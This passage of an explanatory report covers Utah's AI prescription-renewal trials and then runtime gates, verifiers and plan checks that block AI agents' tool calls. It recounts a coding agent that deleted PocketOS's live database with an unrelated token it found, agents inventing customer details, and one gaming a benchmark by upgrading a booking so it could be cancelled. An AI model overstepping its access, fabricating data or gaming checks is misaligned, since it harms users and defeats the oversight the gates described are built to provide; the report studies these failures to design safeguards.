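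Utah can't waive federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

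### Three phases, and how to count the first 250

The contract reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals for each drug class, but the original contract set the number at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a group of medicines now moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

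This is an improvement because, under the original rule, the system could have qualified mostly on blood pressure tablets and then started renewing blood thinners without prior review, after doctors had checked only a few of those renewals. The original drug list has nine classes. If the new groups are the same, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the system can renew drugs in every group without prior review. However, a group can still contain very different drugs, and the common ones may account for most of its 250 reviewed prescriptions.

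The original contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. Utah's office decides whether the results are good enough. Wisconsin, by contrast, required its checking machines to score 99.8%, although that score was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Reviewing a decision afterwards is more useful for a renewal than for an injection. If a doctor spots a mistaken 90-day renewal the next morning, the patient has probably taken only a tablet or two, and a phone call can prevent most of the harm. A monthly review may come after the patient has taken 30 days of tablets, and in phase three at least nine out of ten renewals get no review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will also sample only 10% of cases in phase two, but the contract requires doctors to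 review every renewal in that phase.

### The medical board's demand to stop

In an April 20 letter, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, even if it may look innocuous. The doctor has to check whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right, and whether there are side effects or new interactions. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. Nobody is likely to file an incident report about this harm, so a trial that relies on such reports could easily miss it.

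The board members also objected that they learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They said people with medical backgrounds must review such proposals first. ABC News reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its best argument was that patients were getting the normal standard of care, because the trial was still in phase one, when a licensed doctor reviews every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan now included many of their suggestions. It said phase two would begin only after the system had shown consistent safety, and that the state could change or cancel the trial at any time. The state invited the board to examine the data but noted that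 the board's role was advisory.

This is a good answer to the demand for suspension, provided the doctors check each case properly. It is a weaker answer to the board's underlying objection, which is mainly about what happens once renewals can reach patients before any doctor has seen them. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) also pointed out that the letter didn't give the overall conclusions of the medical professionals who had reviewed the plan.

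Doctronic's own evidence from before the launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. A study co-written by the company's two founders compared the system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and their main diagnoses in 81%. Assessing a new sore throat raises different questions from renewing tablets that a patient has taken for six years. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* says that Mello's analysis also highlighted how limited the evidence before launch was.

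### How much the system knows about a patient

Critics also complained that Doctronic's system doesn't have to see a patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not kidney tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses or notes from the last visit. In its May memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a free video visit before renewing any prescription. It also considered leaving the rules alone. It chose instead to require Doctronic to recommend these steps and record why a patient declined.

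Its reasoning was that ordinary renewals often involve no more information than this. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little review of each one, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, using the pharmacy's records. Requiring a full record would hold the AI system to a higher standard than these services. It would also make renewal harder for people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most from the trial. By one estimate, they make up about 22% of adults in Utah.

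The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know her, whereas the chatbot has only her answers and the prescription records. Past test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system handles. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers only 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, while Doctronic's system can renew a drug for 90 days more than once, up to a limit.

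The office's claim that the drug list removes most of the danger is less convincing. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and those for which a medical record matters most. But the same memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for statins as examples of what a record would add, and the list includes both metformin and statins. It also proposes a recent blood test before Doctronic renews chlorthalidone, which treats high blood pressure.

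The office proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days. If these rules had applied to the patient whose doctor stopped her apixaban, the chatbot would have asked her directly about bleeding. The office also wanted to drop flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets.

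### The first five months of results

The state published results from the first five months in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then looked at those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. If that 97% refers to recommended renewals, 100 typical requests would turn out like this:

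| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 66 |
| System recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 4 |
| System recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 2 |
| System passes the case on, doctor agrees | 19 |
| System passes the case on, doctor finds it overly cautious | 9 |

The 91% applies only to cases the system recommended renewing. Across all requests, doctors agreed with it about 85% of the time. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so it's hard to say how precise these percentages are.

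The results suggest that Doctronic's system sorted requests fairly sensibly. The doctors agreed with 91% of its approvals. If they would have renewed the nine cases they called overly cautious, they would have agreed with a system that approved everything about three quarters of the time. Too much caution is also better than too little at first, though a patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for a doctor can be harmed too.

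The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts a renewal as approved if either of two doctors agreed with the system. The first doctor objected to 9% of renewals. The second reviewed only those, so her review could only raise the approval rate, and she sided with the system in about two thirds of them. If she had reviewed every renewal and also objected to 9%, she would have objected to another 6% that the first doctor had approved. At least one doctor would then have objected to about 15% of renewals, and the approval rate would be about 85% if both doctors had to agree.

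The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic graded its disagreements with doctors on a published scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found possible weaknesses when people deliberately misuse the system, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops keep the system from supplying controlled drugs. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

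A doctor approved every renewal first, so the absence of serious incidents is evidence about the system and the doctor working together, and only weak evidence about how the system would perform alone.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the medical board in June. It acknowledged that AI might reduce paperwork and improve access, but urged the board to oppose renewals without prior review until independent evidence showed they were safe. It argued that agreement rates can't establish safety on their own, and that an evaluation should also test whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses drugs, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also said that the renewals that doctors had questioned were a reason to keep doctors involved, and warned that doctors may trust the system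 too readily.

Utah checks the system's renewal decisions against doctors' opinions, and doctors disagree with each other. A barcode scanner can compare a package with a code that is nearly always correct, but no label shows whether a patient should keep taking a drug. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other.

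The results could mean that the system is about as good as a doctor, but they are also consistent with it being much worse. Reviewers would agree with 91% of renewals if the system made no mistakes and they asked for unnecessary information in the other 9%, but also if the system wrongly approved 18% of renewals and they noticed half of the errors.

Even if the system and the doctors make the same number of mistakes, they may make different ones. Two doctors might disagree about whether to wait for a routine blood test, but that disagreement rarely matters much. An AI system might usually agree with doctors on such questions but occasionally overlook something dangerous that few doctors would miss. An agreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement equally. Grading disagreements by risk, as Doctronic did, helps, but it can't account for mistakes that the reviewer also missed.

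The reviewers are likely to share some of the system's mistakes. They work for Doctronic, review decisions the system has already made, and rely on the history it collected. This makes their review a primed check, like most of those in Sydney. If the chatbot never asked about bleeding, the doctor may approve the apixaban for the same reason the system did.

Doctronic could reduce this problem by having some doctors question the patient themselves and decide before they see the recommendation. It could also test the system on simulated patients for whom the correct answer is known, such as one who takes a blood thinner and reports black stools. Those cases would provide the missing label, as planted errors do for a pharmacy's checker.

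### What 250 or 1,250 cases can show

If reviewers find no serious errors in the 250 cases of phase one, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% by the 3/n rule. If the next 1,000 cases are also free of serious errors, the upper bound falls to 0.24%. At that rate, a system that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make 240 serious errors a year.

As with the robots, these bounds are too low if reviewers miss errors or if the cases aren't independent. Doctronic says many patients come back for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. The early users may also be unusual, and the office admits in its memorandum that their self-selection makes the system's safety hard to judge.

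Under the new rule, each group of medicines gets its own 250 cases and upper bound of 1.2%. That is much better than almost no evidence about blood thinners, but 1.2% would be a high rate of serious errors for them. Showing that serious errors are rarer than one in 10,000 would take 300,000 renewals if doctors review only 10% of them, as in phase three.

Doctors might also make serious errors in at least one in 10,000 renewals. A fair comparison would set the AI system's error rate against that of ordinary renewals, but according to the memorandum, precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited. Without an error rate for ordinary renewals, the trial could show that the AI system is fairly safe, but not whether it is safer than what patients have now.

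The possible benefits are just as uncertain. The state cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year partly because they don't take their medicines. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, which would mean about 37,500 deaths a year if the same share applied to deaths. But his figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals won't help them much.

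### When the system changes

All of these results describe the system as it was during the first five months. Wisconsin makes hospitals repeat their test after a software upgrade, but Doctronic's original contract doesn't require a new review if the company replaces the language model or changes its instructions. Doctronic needs the state's written approval to amend its plan. But the plan already provides for regularly updating the clinical guidelines and training the system on patients' outcomes, so Doctronic could probably make such changes without an amendment.

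The company has already discussed one. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it overly cautious. If it approved all nine such cases in every 100, its approvals would rise from 72 to 81. The change would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily. But the new approvals would be borderline cases, where mistakes are more likely, and the tuned system might also approve some of the 19 that doctors thought it was right to pass to a doctor. The results from phase one couldn't show how often that would happen.

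TechTarget reports that Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start. The office can demand changes to the trial or end it for any reason, so it can order a new review. A clear rule would be safer, because the office can only react to changes it knows about. Doctronic could rerun its simulated patients after each update, and return to prior review if the system did worse on any of them.

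### Utah's other trials

Utah has since approved several more medical trials. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not controlled drugs or antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's app goes further and issues first prescriptions for acne. That trial began in September 2026 and runs until October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

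| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for acne creams and gels |
| Reviewed before sending | 250 prescriptions per group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, daily |
| Later | 5% to 10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
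| Agreement required | None in the original contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Legion's trial looks much stricter than Doctronic's, which has no pass mark, but its results could be misleading. Requiring over 98% agreement allows only four disagreements in 250 requests. If Legion's reviewers wanted more information as often as Doctronic's did, even a flawless system would face about 22 disagreements and fail. Legion's shorter drug list may produce fewer disputes, but the system could also pass because its reviewers stopped questioning it. To interpret a score of 99%, the state would need to know how often the reviewers agree with each other.

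Nolla's pass mark, which comes from the state's general rules for such trials, also requires that the system never miss a "hard stop", a condition that must block the prescription. Hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. This is a better test than agreement alone because it is fairly clear whether a patient meets each of these conditions.

Writing a first prescription gives the AI system more responsibility than renewing an old one, but Nolla's trial may still be safer than Doctronic's. Nolla's app can only choose from approved treatments, all applied to the skin, and a patient can usually stop using a cream before it does much harm. The state's FAQ says the office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, it would have been better to start with acne cream than with a list of drugs that included blood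 thinners.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's trial raises the same federal questions as Doctronic's, including whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, had approval but had not started their trials as of October 8. August AI's system will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's will design pelvic floor exercise plans. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three newest trials could eventually run without human review. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals.

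Utah has also tightened its supervision. The office now has a joint working group with the medical board, and outside evaluators it has approved will vet new proposals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two large hospital systems, have signed on. An independent evaluation of Doctronic's data has begun, but the slides announcing it give no results. Doctronic's contract ran for twelve months from October 2025, and continuing beyond that requires a decision by the office, according to the state's FAQ.

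## Automatic checks on an AI agent's actions

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their businesses. The deletion took one tool call and nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, describes a day spent rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway, which hosted the database, still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, though it eventually did.

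### The check PocketOS lacked

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a login credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway the deletion request.

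Railway's software confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the volume. No software compared the request with the task. A rule against deleting any volume in use by a live service would have blocked the request.

The token also gave the agent far too much access. Crane had created it only to manage web addresses, and he says nothing warned him that it could delete data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

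PocketOS had relied on an instruction in the agent's prompt not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Instructions influence a model's actions, but they can't stop a call. The red warning box on Vanderbilt's cabinet had the same weakness. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause was.

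### How a runtime gate works

A runtime gate is software outside the agent that inspects each tool call before it takes effect. The gate holds the call while it looks up the relevant rules and records. If the call passes, the gate sends it to the tool. Otherwise, the gate blocks it or returns it with a reason so that the agent can propose another.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a $40 kettle, and the agent adds a zero by mistake. The gate compares the proposed refund with the shop's records:

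| Field | Agent's proposed refund | Shop's record of order 1182 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Number 207 | Number 207 | Match |
| Item | Kettle | Kettle, delivered | Match |
| Amount | $400 | $40 paid, $0 refunded so far | No match |
| Refund to | Card ending 4417 | Card ending 4417 | Match |

The gate returns the call with a message that the amount exceeds the price paid. The agent changes the amount to $40, and the refund goes through. If the agent later repeats the call, the gate will block it because the record will show that $40 has already been refunded.

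The details in the agent's call correspond to the barcode, because they identify what is about to go out, and the shop's record corresponds to the medication order. As with a pharmacy's scanner, the check is reliable only if both things it compares are reliable. The gate therefore has to read the order from the shop's database and the customer's identity from the login. If it accepted the agent's own summary of the order, it would only be checking the agent's call against the agent's own account, repeating the mistake of the nurse who pasted in a drug's code from the ordering system.

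An automatic check also has to cover every route to the tool. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, the interface for other software, which carried out deletions immediately. Railway also offers agents a separate connection with short-lived tokens that give access only to the projects a user picks. This is a good design, but an agent can bypass it if it finds a token with broader access in a file.

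Even a perfect match settles only identity. If the customer dropped the kettle, somebody still has to judge whether a refund is appropriate.

### Rules on the order of steps

Some rules specify what must happen before a call. For example, a shop might require an agent to identify the customer before opening an order. A gate that checks each call in isolation can't enforce such a rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that can. Agent-C records each call and its result, then translates this record and the rules into formal logic. A solver checks whether all the rules could still be satisfied if the proposed call went ahead. If not, Agent-C rejects the call.

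When a model's inner workings are open, Agent-C checks each call against the rules while the model is still writing it. It can back up and make the model rewrite a single detail, such as an order number. With commercial models, it has to wait for the whole call and request another if the first breaks a rule.

The researchers used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The researchers added 17 tasks to each group, and in these the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. In one of the original tasks, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that refund, although its instructions included the policy. Agent-C looked up the payment method on record and blocked the refund.

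Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 5 of the 17 forbidden shop tasks (29%) on its own, and in none with Agent-C. No agent running under Agent-C broke a rule in any test, and most completed more ordinary tasks than without it. The checks added time, and one open model, Qwen3-32B, took 44% longer per ordinary task.

### A second model as the gate

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used the same 165 tasks to test a gate that takes less work to set up. A language model checked each call, so no one had to write formal rules. They compared a plain agent with two that added a planner and a verifier, one of which gave the verifier the company's policy. All three agents ran every task three times with each of two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for 2,970 runs in total. The same model served as agent, planner and verifier.

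The verifier caught up to 94% of calls that broke the rules. Even so, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation in most settings, and never more than 5.3%. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process and developers pay for. This increase is the "tax" in the title, though much of it probably comes from the planner, since giving the verifier the policy added little.

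Adding a verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed overall. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of the shop tasks without a verifier and 21.5% with one that had access to the policy. In both cases, almost all of the completed tasks involved a violation.

Agents often failed after the verifier blocked a call, and in the shop tasks few or none recovered. But even runs with no errors succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs in which a blocked call was the only error. Success fell to 7.7% when the agent also made a call that the tool itself couldn't process. So a block alone seems to have had little effect on success, and the main problem was that these models were bad at the tasks.

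The agents also tended to invent information. In one run, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe, 12345" instead. The lookup tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Auditors found such made-up details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. That rate is hard to reconcile with a verifier that catches 94% of bad calls, unless it was mostly catching other kinds of bad calls.

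The gate was also designed to let the agent's last proposal through after three rejections in a row, so that the run could continue. This rule would be unsafe in a pharmacy, but it explains little of the result because it took effect in only 28 runs.

Sah and colleagues suggest that ordinary code should reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier lookup. Names and postcodes come from the customer, so the code would have to check those against what the customer typed. It would then immediately reject "John Doe" if the customer hadn't typed that name.

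### Checking the plan first

A gate that only blocks actions can leave a task half done. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then be blocked from booking the replacement. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool.

In Soteria, the model first writes its plan as a small program, with a branch for each result a tool might return. A program verifier then checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, an airline's policy might forbid cancelling a booking once the passenger has flown part of it. If the plan looks up the booking and its age and then cancels, the verifier reports that the plan never checks for flights already taken. The model gets up to eight attempts to fix its plan. If it still fails, Soteria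 uses the best partly verified version.

The agent doesn't always follow the plan, so a runtime gate still checks each call. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can see which steps of the plan remain and choose one.

The gate, rather than the plan, stopped the violations. In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of runs were free of violations with an unverified plan and 80% with a verified one. Adding the gate raised the share of violation-free runs to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 54% to 60%. Completion presumably rose because the agent could use the plan to decide what to do after the gate blocked an action.

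The full evaluation covered 207 tasks and four models. Besides airline and shop tasks, it included 43 longer ones, such as editing files, from the Toolathlon benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule in some of the tests from the three studies.

| Check | Model | Tasks | Without the check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
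| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C | Qwen3-8B | Shop | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Model as verifier | GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Model as verifier | GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria's results are impressive, but Opus 4.6 completed fewer Toolathlon jobs with it. Without any checks, the model finished 13 of the 43 jobs, 5 of them without a violation. With Soteria, it finished 8, all without a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the eight unchecked jobs with violations would have done.

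Planning also raises the cost when a customer is involved, because the model writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. With Opus 4.6, the average cost of an airline task rose from 32 cents to 80. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

Soteria's advantage over simpler gates may also be smaller than the main results suggest. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three attempts at each plan, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation. AgentSpec, a gate that checks rules without a plan, completed 48.0%, and the difference is within the margin of error.

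### Why the results differ

Model size explains only part of the gap. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model in *The Verifier Tax*, yet with Agent-C it completed 42% of the shop tasks without a violation.

The definition of a violation probably matters more. Sah and colleagues audited each run for invented details, missing confirmations and skipped identity checks. The other two studies counted violations of their own formal rules. One of Agent-C's rules requires an agent to find an order's owner by looking up a customer by email before it opens the order. An agent that guessed the owner's email address would satisfy this rule. The "under 5%" and the "100%" therefore measure different things, and nobody has scored all three systems by the same standard.

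The gates also differ in reliability. A solver applies a written rule the same way every time, whereas a language model can misread a policy. In *The Verifier Tax*, the language model checked the work of an identical model. This raises the risk of common-cause failure, because both models can make the same mistake, just as two nurses can misread the same confusing label.

The gates also differ in the options they give an agent after a block. Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of the airline tasks when working alone. Agent-C prevented all of those violations, but the share of tasks completed properly rose by only 1.5 percentage points, so even with a strong model, blocking a bad call rarely turned a failure into a success.

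Soteria's gains must have come largely from the plan. Opus 4.6 had broken a rule in only 18% of airline tasks, but its success rate rose by 36 points with Soteria, so most of the new successes were on tasks it had previously failed without breaking a rule. In the shop tasks, it had often gathered all the right information and then passed the customer to a human, whereas the plan included an instruction to go ahead with the exchange.

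### What 100% conformance means

Both Agent-C and Soteria score 100% for conformance, the share of runs in which the agent broke none of the written rules. This is a real achievement, because instructions alone score far lower. But a gate that blocks every violation of its rules will score 100% whatever the rules are, even if there are none. If an agent attempts 1,000 harmful calls and the rules forbid 900 of them, the gate stops those 900 and lets the other 100 through, and conformance is still 100%.

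The checks therefore work as intended only if the rules match what people meant, which researchers call the specification problem. One of Agent-C's own rules shows how easily a mismatch can occur. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless another rule or the shop's refund software blocked it.

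Writing formal rules is slow, specialised work, so developers want a model to do it. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop's plain-English policy. With those rules, Qwen3-8B scored 100% for conformance and completed 42.11% of tasks, the same results as with the handwritten rules. If the researchers measured conformance against the model's rules, the 100% was guaranteed. The completion rate is better evidence, because it shows the new rules didn't block legitimate work. But the test used only ordinary customers, so it didn't cover attempts to exploit a missing rule, which is when a missing rule matters most.

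A model also wrote the first draft of Soteria's rules. The researchers then compared the rules with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks. They still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results. A company using such a gate might discover a missing rule only after an agent had taken an action that the rule would have blocked.

There is some evidence that models are poor at this kind of translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Describing a whole planning problem is probably harder than writing one rule about refunds, and newer models may do better. The review gives most of the field's main findings its lowest grade for certainty because each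 is based on only one or two studies.

A developer can test the rules the same way a pharmacy can test its checkers, by planting errors. Someone who didn't write the rules drafts several hundred calls that should fail, such as a refund to a stranger's gift card, and counts how many the gate stops.

### When there is no order to match

A refund is easy to check because the shop already has a record of the purchase, but many of the jobs people give to agents have no such record. For example, PocketOS had no list of volumes for the agent to delete, because nobody wanted it to delete any. Software can compare one of Doctronic's renewals with the old prescription, but it has nothing to compare with a patient's first prescription from Nolla's app.

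A gate can still enforce broad limits on such jobs, such as allowing the agent to change files in only one folder and delete nothing. It can also require a record to be created before the agent acts. In the tests of Agent-C, a tool recorded the customer's approval of a proposed change, and the rules could require that approval before the change went ahead. The difficulty then falls to the person who approves the change.

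Harm can also come from a series of steps that the rules allow individually. In one of Soteria's airline tasks, a customer wants to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation, though a business class booking would. Without any checks, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded the booking to business class, then cancelled it, and received full marks on the benchmark. According to He and colleagues, this is a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. They add that Soteria's gate would have blocked the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked for flights already taken. But an agent that made that check, upgraded the booking and looked it up again would apparently satisfy the cancellation rule as written.

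Once someone has noticed a trick like this, they can write a rule against it, such as one that judges the booking by the class it had when the customer first asked. Writing rules against tricks nobody has thought of is much harder.

Another approach is to estimate how likely a sequence of actions is to end in a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the room breaks no rule, but each further errand makes a violation more likely. ProbGuard sorts the robot's past behaviour into a few situations, such as "stove on, robot away", and counts how often each one led to another. From these counts it calculates the chance that the robot will stay safe, and steps in when that chance falls below a set level.

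In tests on simulated household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved about 80% of task completions. Stopping the agent outright cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but preserved fewer completions. Both reductions are useful, but neither method guarantees safe behaviour. An expert still has to specify which situations are unsafe, and a developer who replaces the model has to collect new counts.

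### Undo, spending limits and trial runs

Rules will miss some harmful calls, so it helps to limit the damage those calls can do. The week of the deletion, Railway changed its API so that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The software schedules the deletion, waits, and then carries it out unless someone has cancelled it. This works even if nobody predicted why an agent might delete the wrong thing.

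An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. Crane noticed within minutes, but a 48-hour period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closes at weekends might not have looked by then. The agent also must not be able to shorten the period or empty the bin itself.

Backups need the same protection. When the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it. This common-cause failure left him with a copy three months old. Railway recovered the rest of the data, partly because it keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it now delays the deletion of customers' backups too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a less fortunate case, in which months of work on a finished season were lost.

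Many actions have no undo. A company can't unsend an email, and it may not get a refund back once the customer has spent it. For payments, a spending limit can cap the loss:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

If an agent can refund at most $500 a day and someone reviews its refunds every three days, it can lose no more than $1,500 between reviews, however it goes wrong. The limit has to apply to the total. Soteria's airline rules fix the compensation for a cancelled flight at $100 per passenger, which rules out an absurdly large payment, but an agent could still wrongly make a thousand payments of $100. The software also has to count across every copy of the agent, or ten copies could spend ten times the limit. Limiting the number of actions wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because a single deletion was enough to cause the harm.

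A trial run shows what an action would do before it is carried out. Railway's dashboard can collect proposed changes, show what would be different, and wait for the user's approval before applying them. In a chemical plant, the trial can be a simulation. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that advise plant operators, with one version for a reactor and one for a distillation column. It checks whether each proposed action is supported by sound evidence and falls within the system's authority, then simulates what the action would do. A good score elsewhere can't make up for failing any of these checks.

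Two features of the test would also suit a live gate. First, the test's designers set how far ahead the simulation must run, so the AI system can't hide a delayed explosion by asking for a shorter run. Second, the system can propose to hold, verify or escalate, and these count as proper actions when the evidence is poor. Without those options, an agent that has to choose between acting and failing will sometimes act when it shouldn't. Misra and colleagues stress that a pass shows only that one action met one written description of the plant, so the specification problem remains.

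A trial run in a copy of a system is safe only if nothing in the copy can affect the real system. PocketOS's agent was working in a copy when it found a token that also worked on the real system.

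## Human approval and second-model review of an AI agent's actions

Written rules can't settle every action an agent might take, so most agent products leave some decisions to the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 products, 59 research papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products asked the user before taking some actions, 16 let users limit which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let users write standing rules.

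The survey, which runs to April 2026, also reports that no product relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That changed the same month, when OpenAI released a model that reviews the actions of its coding agent, Codex. In August, Anthropic made a similar reviewer the default for most users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

### What a permission prompt shows and covers

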